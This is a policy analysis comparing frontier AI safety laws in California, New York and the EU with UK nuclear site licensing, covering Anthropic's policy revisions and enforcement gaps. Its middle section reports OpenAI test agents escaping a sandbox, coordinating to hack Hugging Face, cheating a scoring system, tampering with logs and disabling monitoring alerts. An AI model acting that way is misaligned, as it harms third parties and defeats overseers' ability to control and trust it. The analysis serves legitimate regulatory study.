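Anthropic amended the policy in April (twice), May and July 2026. In the first April revision, it clarified that it could still pause in situations the policy did not cover. In the second, it let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and veto the choice of reviewers. From July, Anthropic had to disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report, although it had to show the full text to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance.

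The changes to the thresholds are harder to judge. One threshold in version 3.0 covered models that could significantly help a moderately resourced team with expert backing make new biological or chemical weapons, with potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May, it has covered models that could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit, and the potential damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19.

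The change narrows the threshold in one way and widens it in another. A model that saved a team a year of work but could not replace the missing specialist might have crossed the old threshold, but would not cross the new one. The new threshold also covers a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19, which the old one did not. Anthropic justifies the change in half a sentence of its changelog, saying the new threshold would "better track the threat model of concern".

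Anthropic also rewrote the threshold for automated AI research in April and again in July, when it decided that a constant rate of progress would not meet it, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It said it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which had proved hard to define. The same threshold determines which models count as highly capable, and therefore when the promises to delay apply.

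### Whether SB 53 could have stopped the rewrite

SB 53 had been in force for less than eight weeks when version 3.0 took effect. Anthropic published the new text and its reasons on the same day, well within the act's 30-day limit for material changes. The act does not require the justification to be persuasive, so the half-sentence on biological weapons might also have met the requirement.

It is not clear that the rule applied. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary in the opening sentence, and a footnote on the meaning of "catastrophic risk" says that where laws such as SB 53 define the term by specific thresholds, Anthropic deals with them in "separate compliance frameworks". If the rule covers only those frameworks, the Attorney General cannot enforce the document in which Anthropic made and then withdrew its promise to pause. A developer could then publicize an ambitious voluntary policy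 while having a legal duty to follow only a more modest compliance framework.

The ban on misleading statements would cover both, because it applies to any materially false statement about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If Anthropic had privately decided never to pause but kept its promise to pause on its website, the Attorney General could have had a case. The ban therefore gives a company a reason to withdraw a promise it no longer means to keep, which leaves the public with an accurate account of a weaker policy.

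The act's other provisions would not have helped either. An employee who thought the rewrite dangerous could have reported it to the Attorney General, but the Attorney General could not have ordered Anthropic to restore the old text. The state also could not plausibly have argued that a long policy with regular risk reports had too little content to count as a framework.

Regulators elsewhere might have had more grounds to challenge the rewrite. Anthropic has signed the EU Code, which requires it to send the AI Office each new version of its Safety and Security Framework and lets it release a model only if it finds the risk acceptable. The AI Office could reasonably ask how a risk that Anthropic called high became acceptable because its rivals were creating the same risk. New York will require a framework to describe in detail how a developer handles each topic it must cover. Anthropic writes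 in its voluntary policy that it cannot yet "give highly specific advance detail" about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so its New York framework would need to be more specific. ONR could have refused the change, since a British nuclear licensee can't alter an approved document without ONR's consent.

### Whether enforcement makes companies promise less

Anthropic's policy shows how vague commitments reduce a developer's legal risk. If SB 53 had applied to the first version, finishing a round of tests three days late would have been a breach, and the dates alone would have been enough to prove it. To enforce version 3.0's promise to delay, the Attorney General would have to show that Anthropic had clear evidence about its rivals' unreleased models. The roadmap goals are easier to check, but Anthropic has said that they are not commitments, so missing one would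 probably not be a breach.

This supports a common objection to laws like SB 53, that companies will promise less once a court can enforce their promises. Under a voluntary policy, a company can set ambitious goals and admit when it falls short, as Anthropic did in 2024. If every admission could bring a penalty, it would have a reason to admit less. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, treats the amount of detail in frameworks as a choice that California still has to make. If the state asks for more detail, it will need to consider that companies may promise and admit less.

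The changes since January 2026 give the objection only limited support. Anthropic moved away from hard commitments soon after SB 53 took effect, and it keeps its legal compliance documents apart from its main policy. Both would be expected if the objection were right. But Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because of competition, and it had been replacing precise rules with flexible ones since October 2024, when no American law enforced them. The later amendments also include new duties, such as the Trust's veto over reviewers.

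Fear of SB 53 is also an unlikely motive because the penalty is small. The stock market valued Anthropic at about $1.3 trillion in late November 2026 (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), so a $1 million fine would hardly matter to it. The chance of being caught may be small too, because SB 53 has no systematic check on compliance, which is the main criticism in ARI's policy brief *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). Lawsuits under other laws may worry companies more, since California is already using OpenAI's alleged failure to follow its internal policies against the company.

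A developer that promises little may still act cautiously. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced several voluntary restrictions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). According to Scripps News, the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next model from November to January. It would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on later ones. Amodei described the six-week training delay as proactive rather than a response to a particular danger. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the standard Anthropic wants others to match "woefully inadequate" and argued that Anthropic also speeds up the race by competing to lead the industry.

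Anthropic can end these restrictions as freely as it adopted them. Amodei also wants a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that his proposals include mandatory safety thresholds and government power to block models that fail independent tests. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause mainly because its rivals might not pause, and a threshold that bound every developer would largely remove that reason.

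## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

SB 53 had been in force for six months when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. An agent is a model that carries out a task on its own, using tools such as a browser or a command line. The attack was a clear loss of control, but a California official concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report it.

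### What happened

Most of the public facts come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. The company was running ExploitGym, 898 exercises that test whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The tests ran in a sandbox, which should have kept the agents off the internet and away from OpenAI's other systems.

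A research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release caused most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, also took part, but without the safeguards in the versions customers use.

The exercises include 198 that no model has ever solved. Agents working on separate exercises began leaving one another messages on an improvised message board, and 93 per cent of the exercises they mentioned there were among those 198. Some agents got onto the internet to look for the answers, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts such material. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. The attacking agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded private code. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging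 Face recovered about 17,600 actions, and that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets apparently linked to security tests.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and told law enforcement, but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer checking on its own data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about its own systems. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that both companies were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI made this public on 21 July.

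OpenAI had passed up earlier chances to stop the tests. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alarm led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised there was no need to stop it. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of an internal system. Staff took the system offline and closed the gaps they knew about, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day agents were on the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these warnings could have triggered an earlier response.

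OpenAI also let outsiders study the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on six days of work at the company's premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In a short account of the same investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents found a cheat for the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it, and tried to tamper with logs.

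On 20 July OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests and blocked anyone from running them again. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work on the family of research models, though it found one more version running on 29 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it.

### What developers have to report

SB 53 and the RAISE Act recognise the same four kinds of critical safety incident:

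- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

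In California a developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to tell the Office of Emergency Services. New York's act allows 72 hours. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets fixed deadlines for these reports, counted from when a signatory becomes aware that its model was involved.

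| Type of serious incident under the Code | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

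The signatory then sends an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The deadline for cybersecurity breaches matters because the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention them. A company that has not signed the Code could argue that an attack that exposed no personal data and damaged nothing is not a serious incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Meta, which refused to sign, disclosed a similar breakout a few days after OpenAI did.

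### Whether OpenAI had to report it in California

No one is known to have been hurt, and nothing suggests that the damage came near $1 billion. That leaves only deception of the developer as a possible ground for a report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The Institute for Law & AI is less certain, writing in a commentary that it seems "far from clear" whether the breach triggered a duty to report under the California, New York or Illinois law.

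The case for a duty to report became stronger after Snow spoke. On 26 August OpenAI disclosed that agents had tried to erase or alter records to hide their cheating from the scoring system. The investigators from METR and Redwood reported the same. In November, the state accused OpenAI in its complaint of developing models that "attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior".

OpenAI could reply that it found little evidence that the agents tried to mislead human reviewers, and that none of the attempts it observed affected the records its graders and monitors ultimately see. It could also argue that a program that marks a test may not count as "controls or monitoring", and that breaking through a security barrier is not necessarily deceptive. Using someone else's credentials comes closer to deception.

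The exception for tests designed to elicit deception would probably not help the company, because ExploitGym measures hacking skill. It also would not matter that the agents were working inside OpenAI. The section, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires an incident report to state whether the incident involved internal use of a model, so the Legislature must have expected that some incidents would.

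The hardest question is whether the agents' conduct demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI described the attack as the first known case of a group of automated agents "acting offensively without authorization" and called it a critical shift in security. But in later experiments, OpenAI's usual instructions and software for customers cut the models' tendency to attack other systems during the test by a factor of more than 100. A developer could use that result to argue that the danger came mainly from the unusual test conditions.

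No court has interpreted that phrase, but a careful developer would have had good reason to send a report. No report to the office is publicly known, but the act keeps such reports confidential, so OpenAI may have sent one.

A later episode fits the definition better because the agents interfered with actual monitoring rather than a test's scoring system. The Associated Press reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI announced in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI reported that case to the state either.

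### How the answer changes in New York and the EU

If the RAISE Act had been in force in July, its identical definition would have raised the same doubts. New York's shorter deadline would have helped only if the definition had been broader. If both states had required developers to report any serious loss of control, even one that hurt nobody, and OpenAI had recognised what it discovered on 5 July as one, California's deadline would have been 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. New York's would have been 8 July, three days before the agents broke in.

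The EU Code fits the facts much better. A cyberattack on another company probably counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, and OpenAI has signed the Code, so it had until 25 July to make its first report. OpenAI reportedly briefed the European Commission before going public on 21 July. If that briefing contained everything the Code requires, OpenAI met the deadline.

The deadline arguably came earlier. By 5 July OpenAI knew that agents had gained administrator-level control of one of its own systems. If that was already a serious breach, the first report was due by 10 July, the day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI could answer that the breach was internal and that it believed it had fixed the problem. It could also argue that the Act does not cover testing before release, but that view is disputed, and the defence is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

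### What OpenAI's own framework required

SB 53 makes a developer's framework enforceable, so OpenAI could have broken the act even if it had nothing to report. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework required sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deployed a model that reached the "High" level, and during development as well if a model reached "Critical". OpenAI had not deployed the prototype, so it probably did not break the rule for High models.

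It is harder to say whether the prototype was Critical. For cybersecurity, that level includes a model that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's technical report describes agents that could "successfully attack hardened production environments", which sounds very similar. But hundreds of agents worked on the attack together, and they used credentials that people had accidentally left on the internet, so OpenAI could reasonably argue that no single model had reached the level. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, assesses models' capabilities and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, so the people who would have to follow the stricter rule also decide whether it applies. Fortune noted that OpenAI issued a warning about the Critical level for its next model, Astra, less than a month after disclosing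 the attack.

The framework's safeguards against deception and sabotage raise a similar problem. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI read the framework narrowly, as requiring these safeguards only when a model has long-range autonomy as well as high cyber risk. The prototype might need them even on that reading, because OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for working with other agents. OpenAI could reply that the rule does not cover internal use by a small group of researchers running tests.

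California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI broke its internal policies. The complaint's opening pages describe those policies only in general terms, so it is unclear whether the state means the Preparedness Framework or other documents.

### The rules OpenAI rewrote

In its August report, OpenAI promised to extend its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and tests of its most capable models. The monitoring had concentrated on its staff's own use of coding agents. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity becoming apparent. If the security, safety and research teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI also promised to define which behaviour staff must escalate, who must respond, and who may stop a test or approve its restart. It estimated that the new monitoring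 would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

These commitments are much more precise than those in most frameworks, and outsiders could check them if they had access to the records. But OpenAI is adding the escalation rules to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan, so the Attorney General could enforce the 30-minute rule under SB 53 only if OpenAI also put it in its published framework.

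The new system did badly in its first publicly known test. According to the complaint, as reported by IBTimes UK, an agent escaped from its sandbox during training on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. If that account is right, the company missed its own target for pausing work by a wide margin, although it caught the problem far sooner than it had in July.

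According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, OpenAI also published a framework on 16 September for disclosing such incidents, and promised to lean towards openness "even when significance is uncertain". This promise is broader than SB 53's duty to report, but OpenAI decides how to apply it and can withdraw it.

### Official reactions

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has gone furthest by suing OpenAI. His complaint accuses the company of endangering the public and obstructing his investigation. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the complaint's claim that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted correspondence. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

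The complaint also compares OpenAI's public reports with what it told the state. According to IBTimes UK, by the time Bonta sued, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases in which it lost control of agents but had told investigators of more than 80. The larger figure covers losses of control during testing, not successful attacks on other organisations, and some cases may have been trivial. Still, an official relying on OpenAI's public reports would have known about only a third of them.

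The Pennsylvania Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that 15 states had jointly demanded answers from OpenAI. The Iowa Attorney General, another member, said the coalition regarded OpenAI's failure to ensure its products were safe as an imminent risk to the states' residents. Reuters reports that several attorneys general are investigating breaches connected with OpenAI's models.

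METR testified to Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. Reuters reported in November that members were debating a bill to require independent security audits of the most powerful models. The European Commission has so far only requested information.

On 4 September Scott Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, who wrote their states' AI safety laws, asked the leading developers to negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of development, with outside bodies to verify it. They warned that the technology would probably advance faster than "the current speed of government action" (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026), and presented the agreement as an addition to new laws.

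### Who could have ordered a halt

On 27 June, OpenAI's own staff were the ones who could stop the tests. No California official could have ordered a halt under SB 53, even with a full report of the alarm. Bonta could have asked a judge for an order under the older laws his lawsuit relies on, but he would first have needed to know about the tests, and he did not sue until four months after the attack.

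The RAISE Act would not have changed this. Even in its first version, which provided for injunctions, the ban on dangerous deployment did not cover evaluation.

The European Commission's enforcement powers began 12 days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Even if they had begun earlier, an order to withdraw a model from the market would have had no effect on a prototype that was never on sale. It is unsettled how far the Act covers testing, so it is unclear whether the Commission could now order a company to stop an internal test.

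A British nuclear licensee in a similar position would have less freedom. Suppose its engineers are testing a cooling system and an alarm shows that the test has spread to equipment outside the plan. Under LC22 the licensee would have had to justify the experiment in writing, and perhaps wait for ONR's consent. LC7 requires the licensee to have adequate arrangements for notifying, recording, investigating and reporting incidents on the site, whether or not anyone is hurt. Once ONR knew, it could halt the experiment or, under LC31, shut down the plant until it consented to a restart. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests two days after it found that agents had taken over an internal system, without needing anyone else's permission. ONR would still depend on the licensee's staff to recognise what the alarm meant and pass it on, which OpenAI's on-call staff did not do in June.

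## The nuclear duty and the AI laws compared point by point

The table compares the UK nuclear site licence with the three AI regimes. It treats the RAISE Act as already in force and assumes that the developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice.

| | UK nuclear licence | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External standard | Arrangements must be adequate | None clearly stated | None clearly stated, but the framework must give detail | Methods must be state of the art, but the developer defines acceptable risk |
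| Argument that a given activity is safe | Safety case for each operation that may affect safety | Summary of risk assessments for each new model | Same as SB 53 | Model Report for each model |
| Regulator's judgement of sufficiency | ONR judges arrangements and safety cases | None | None | AI Office can judge, normally after release |
| Control over amendments | ONR must approve changes to documents it has approved | Developer publishes changes and reasons within 30 days | Same as SB 53 | Developer sends changes and reasons to the AI Office within 5 business days |
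| Hold points | Wherever ONR specifies one | None | None | None |
| Power to stop | ONR can shut down any operation on the site | None | None | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Inspection | ONR inspects and can order tests | None | None | Commission can demand documents and evaluate models |
| Staff competence and independent internal advice | Qualified staff, and a safety committee with an independent member | Developer describes its governance | Same as SB 53 | Developer assigns responsibility for risk |
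| Sanction | Unlimited fine, prison for individuals, loss of licence | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover |

### Where the regimes differ most

ONR can find fault with a licensee's arrangements for producing safety cases or with a particular safety case. An AI developer's framework corresponds to the arrangements, and its report on a new model roughly corresponds to the safety case. California and New York require both documents, but neither state gives any official the job of deciding whether they are good enough.

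None of the AI laws provides for hold points. A nuclear licensee has to wait while ONR assesses its evidence, but an AI company can sell its model before the AI Office has read the Model Report. Licensees therefore have a strong reason to produce good evidence early. They also lose money whenever ONR is slow, which is probably one reason the British taskforce found nuclear regulation so costly.

Under LC29, ONR can also require a licensee, after consulting it, to carry out extra tests and send in the results. The European Commission can test a model itself. Neither American act directly gives officials a right to see a developer's test records, so an Attorney General has to rely on general powers such as the subpoena power Bonta used on OpenAI. Before the cyber tests resumed on 7 July 2026, a regulator with ONR's power could have made OpenAI show that its agents could no longer reach the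 internet.

According to ONR's handbook, the members of a licensee's nuclear safety committee must together be able to advise "authoritatively and, so far as is reasonably practicable, independently". An American developer only has to describe its governance, and a committee of its own executives would meet that requirement. Licensees must also rehearse their emergency arrangements as often as ONR specifies, while California and New York only require developers to describe how they respond to incidents. A rehearsal might have helped OpenAI's on-call staff respond to the alarm on 27 June.

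### A threshold that no model reaches

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue sets its biological threshold absurdly high. A model reaches it only if, in all 20 of 20 simulated attempts and with no human help, it designs a pathogen deadlier than smallpox and gets a laboratory to make it. No existing model comes close. The company publishes the framework, runs the simulations on every model and reports the results accurately.

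The company also runs a trial that the framework does not mention. Untrained volunteers try a harmless laboratory task that stands in for a dangerous one, and 25 per cent succeed with only the internet, compared with 65 per cent with the company's new model. The model has not reached the threshold, so the company releases it with no filter for biological questions.

In California, the company appears to have complied with SB 53, because its framework covers all ten matters and it has followed the framework exactly. It may not have to disclose the volunteer trial, because the act requires it to summarise assessments "conducted pursuant to" its framework (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*), and this trial was not one of them.

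The Attorney General could argue that a threshold no model can reach mitigates nothing, so the document is not really a framework. The company would reply that the framework also covers cyberattacks and other risks, and that the threshold will matter one day. The Attorney General would have a better argument under the ban on misleading statements. If the company announced that its model "did not reach our threshold for biological risk", the statement would be true, but a court could find it misleading because the company knew about the trial. The company would also struggle to show that it made the statement in good faith.

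The state would first have to learn about the trial. The scientist who ran it could report it to the Attorney General and would have legal protection if her job included assessing such risks. The act (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) also lets the Attorney General pass her report to the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government. If the state sued under SB 53 and won, the company would pay up to $1 million for each misleading statement, and the model would stay on sale.

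New York's Attorney General could make the same arguments. The duty to describe the framework in detail would not help, because a threshold of 20 attempts out of 20 is already detailed. DIGIT could adopt a regulation requiring developers to publish their reasons for each threshold, but it probably could not order this company to lower a threshold. The scientist would have to rely on the state's general employment law for protection.

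In the EU, the threshold would meet the Code's requirement for at least one tier above the model's current level. But the company would also have to justify the threshold, and it could hardly produce a state-of-the-art estimate of the risk without including its own trial. The AI Office would receive the full framework, and could demand the trial results and test the model itself.

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation and copyright. The provision that allows this does not mention Article 55, which contains the duty to reduce systemic risk. The next provision lets the Commission request safeguards, but only after it has evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The power to restrict or recall a model does not require this evaluation or finding,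 although the Commission may use it only where "necessary and appropriate". On paper, it might therefore be easier for the Commission to recall a model than to request a safeguard such as a filter.

The AI Office would probably start with the "structured dialogue" that Article 93 allows, and customers could keep using the model in the meantime. Enforcement might come later for older models, because providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

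A nuclear licensee could try something similar with its scheme for classifying modifications. It could reserve Category 1, which gets the fullest review, for radiation doses that no accident on its site could cause, so that no modification received that review. Following the scheme exactly would not be a defence, because LC22 requires the arrangements themselves to be adequate. ONR could require the scheme to be submitted for its approval and then reject it, require its consent for particular modifications, and halt work under way. If it prosecuted, it would have to prove that the scheme was inadequate, which should not be hard. But ONR would first have to notice the problem, and it might not, since American officials approved oil-spill plans for the Gulf with equally obvious faults.

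### What the AI laws do better

Any biologist could see that the threshold was unreachable as soon as the company published its framework. None of the 36 nuclear licence conditions requires a licensee to publish its safety cases or its arrangements. The licensee sends documents to ONR, and if ONR's inspectors miss a fault, few outsiders could catch it.

Both American acts also provide for anyone to report a critical safety incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires DIGIT to set up a way to do this, and SB 53 requires the same of California's Office of Emergency Services. Officials may review these reports but don't have to. An organisation in Hugging Face's position could use the system to report an attack before the developer realised that its own agents were responsible.

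The licence conditions have no counterpart to SB 53's protection for whistleblowers. LC23 requires the person supervising an operation to report signs of danger, but it does not protect that person from dismissal, which is a matter for general employment law. SB 53 requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights, for example in a yearly written notice. The protection covers warnings about any general-purpose model a frontier developer makes, including models below the computing threshold. From 2027 the Attorney General must give the Legislature a yearly anonymised summary of whistleblowers' reports.

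Legislators also adopted these laws quickly. Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, and Newsom signed it less than nine months later. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives the final votes as 29 to 8 in the Senate and 45 to 7 in the Assembly. The votes came only a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. New York's amendment took less than three months from introduction to signature, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter finished about nine months after the Commission appointed them, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

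A licensing system would have taken much longer to start, because the government would first have had to recruit inspectors, write guidance and assess every developer. The American laws could start sooner because the largest developers had already written frameworks and the state did not have to assess them. Companies release new models several times a year, so an early duty to publish is worth having even if it is weak.

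### Proposals for AI safety cases and licences

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system for frontier AI closer to ONR's. Legislators would first require developers to meet broad principles, such as reducing risk to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent third parties would closely oversee how developers met them, and governments would urgently hire people who could judge whether developers had complied. The rules would become more specific as good practice emerged. The paper suggests that developers might have to submit a safety case before deploying a new frontier system, and that some officials might work permanently in developers' offices.

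In the simplest AI safety case, the developer would argue that its model cannot do serious harm. For biological weapons, it might show that novices perform no better with the model than without it. If they do perform better, the developer would need to argue that its safeguards will prevent misuse, with evidence such as the results of attempts to get round its filters. The company with the unreachable threshold could make neither argument, because novices in its own trial did better with the model and it has no filters. The company can leave this problem out of its framework, which only has to explain when the company will act, not why it is safe to do nothing.

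A law that requires a safety case could make the developer keep it on file, send it to a regulator, or wait until the regulator accepts it. Only the last would work like a licence. Schuett and colleagues want the regulator to receive the safety case before deployment and to be able to correct poor practices. Their proposal is stronger than the EU's rule on Model Reports but would not require consent for every release.

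In November 2026 Amodei called for government power to block models that fail independent tests, which would be closer to licensing. But if a regulator set the tests in advance, the rule would be prescriptive, and a model could pass every test and still be dangerous in a way no one had tested for. A safety case would at least require the developer to look for such dangers.

### Whether AI has any good practice to judge by

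ONR's inspectors can call an arrangement inadequate partly because they have decades of good practice to compare it with. AI has much less established practice. Schuett and colleagues wrote that best practices for testing dangerous capabilities did not yet exist and that the science was far from rigorous.

But they saw this as a reason to start with principles instead of prescribing particular tests. They also argue that it is much easier to judge a safety practice than to specify one. The invented threshold supports this claim, because a biologist can see that it is useless without knowing what the right threshold is. Choosing between two careful frameworks is harder. If one developer adds safeguards when its model raises novices' success rate by 15 percentage points and another waits until 25, a regulator would have little basis for accepting one and rejecting the other. An adequacy test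 would therefore be most reliable against the worst frameworks, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act do least about.

Such a test would also create uncertainty for developers. When Hochul signed the first RAISE text, she complained in a memorandum, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Schuett and colleagues argue that frontier developers are few and rich enough to cope with uncertainty. This is a fair answer for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but less so for a start-up that the EU's rules cover because of its model's size.

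The history of nuclear power only partly supports the principles-first approach. Schuett and colleagues note that American nuclear regulation began with concrete rules and became more principle-based later, the opposite of what they recommend for AI. The nuclear regulator's in-house experts wrote those early rules. But most AI experts work for the companies, so governments are less able to write good rules at the start.

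### Whether regulators have the staff

The lack of experts also makes it harder for a regulator to judge frameworks. Schuett and colleagues assumed in 2024 that regulators already had, or would soon have, some of the expertise needed to judge safety cases. That assumption still looks optimistic for the American states, because New York's office has only just begun hiring full-time staff and California has no equivalent office.

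Regulators could borrow some of the expertise. A recital to the EU AI Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, provides for independent experts to carry out evaluations on the AI Office's behalf. New York could use the researchers at Binghamton and the fees that DIGIT charges developers, but SB 53 provides for no such fees. There are also few enough large developers that perhaps 20 good scientists could read every framework carefully, although they would need to be independent of the companies. Schuett and colleagues warn that regulators who work closely with developers may come to share their point of view.

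The shortage of experts matters more for some powers than for others. A court can apply an external standard with the help of expert witnesses, and a duty to publish changes in advance needs hardly any staff. But a duty to approve every release needs a large expert staff, and a government that created that duty before it had the staff might repeat the mistake officials made with the Gulf oil-spill plans.

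### Fixed sites and known physics

A nuclear site licence gives the site's address and defines the number and type of installations allowed there, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation. Unlike a reactor, an AI model can be copied and sent abroad, and anyone who obtains its weights can run it without the developer. Nuclear engineers can calculate how hot a cooling pond will get if the pumps fail, but no one can calculate how a model will respond to every question its users might ask.

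The lack of a fixed site is a problem mainly after release. Until then, the model normally runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, and the developer decides who can use it. A law could attach conditions to the company and to activities such as a large training run, internal use or release, instead of to a place. Once a company has published a model's weights for anyone to download, no regulator can shut the model down. Only a judgement made before release can prevent harm from those models, so the lack of a fixed site is a reason to have hold points.

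The objection about physics is harder to answer. An AI developer can use the volunteers' success at a harmless task as a stand-in for the danger from real attackers, but that link is much less certain than the one between water temperature and fuel damage. An AI safety case would have to rely more on judgement and leave wider margins. If regulators demanded as much confidence as they do for a reactor, they might have to refuse every advanced model.

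A safety case can be poor even when the physics is well understood, as when the Nimrod's missed an ordinary fire hazard. A regulator that cannot predict a model's behaviour can still check whether the developer has looked for dangers, used realistic tests and taken bad results seriously. ONR makes similar checks on how licensees have considered software faults and human error, which are also hard to predict.

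### Disclosure as a first stage

SB 53's supporters can fairly say that the Legislature meant the law as a beginning. In the bill's findings, in AGORA's copy, the Legislature calls for a law to "track the frontier" of AI research and alert policymakers and the public to serious risks. It also anticipates that "additional legislation may be needed" if smaller companies' models become dangerous. On this view, comparing SB 53 with a licensing system that Britain has refined since the 1960s is unfair, because California first needs the information that disclosure will produce.

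This explains why the act is modest, but the act does not provide for a second stage. The Department of Technology's yearly review covers only definitions, and the finding about additional legislation concerns which companies the law should cover, not what it should require of them. New York's act is slightly better because DIGIT's annual report can recommend changes to any part of the act.

Schuett and colleagues also propose regulating in stages, but they would start with a principle and close oversight and add detailed rules later. They accept that legislators can already write specific rules about what developers should report about their models, and SB 53 does this reasonably well. California has therefore adopted one of the easier parts of their proposal, but not the general duty or the oversight.

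Disclosure may also give the Legislature less information than it hopes for, since a developer can leave out tests that its framework does not mention. A legislature that relies on these documents to learn whether stronger rules are needed may not find out until there is an accident.

### The smallest changes that would close the gaps

Most of the gaps need only a sentence or two of new law.

| Gap | California and New York | EU |
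|---|---|---|
| External standard | Require frameworks to reduce catastrophic risk appropriately | Publish guidance on acceptable risk |
| Argument that a given activity is safe | Require reports to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, using all relevant tests | None needed |
| Regulator's judgement of sufficiency | Let a state office send back an inadequate framework with reasons | Add Article 55 to the first part of Article 93 |
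| Control over amendments | Require developers to publish weaker terms 30 days before they take effect | Require developers to send weaker terms to the AI Office before they take effect |
| Hold points | Require reports 30 days before release, and let the office postpone it | The same, for Model Reports |
| Power to stop | Let the Attorney General ask a court for an order | State that the Act covers tests that could affect outside systems |
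| Inspection | Give officials a right to see full frameworks and test records | None needed |
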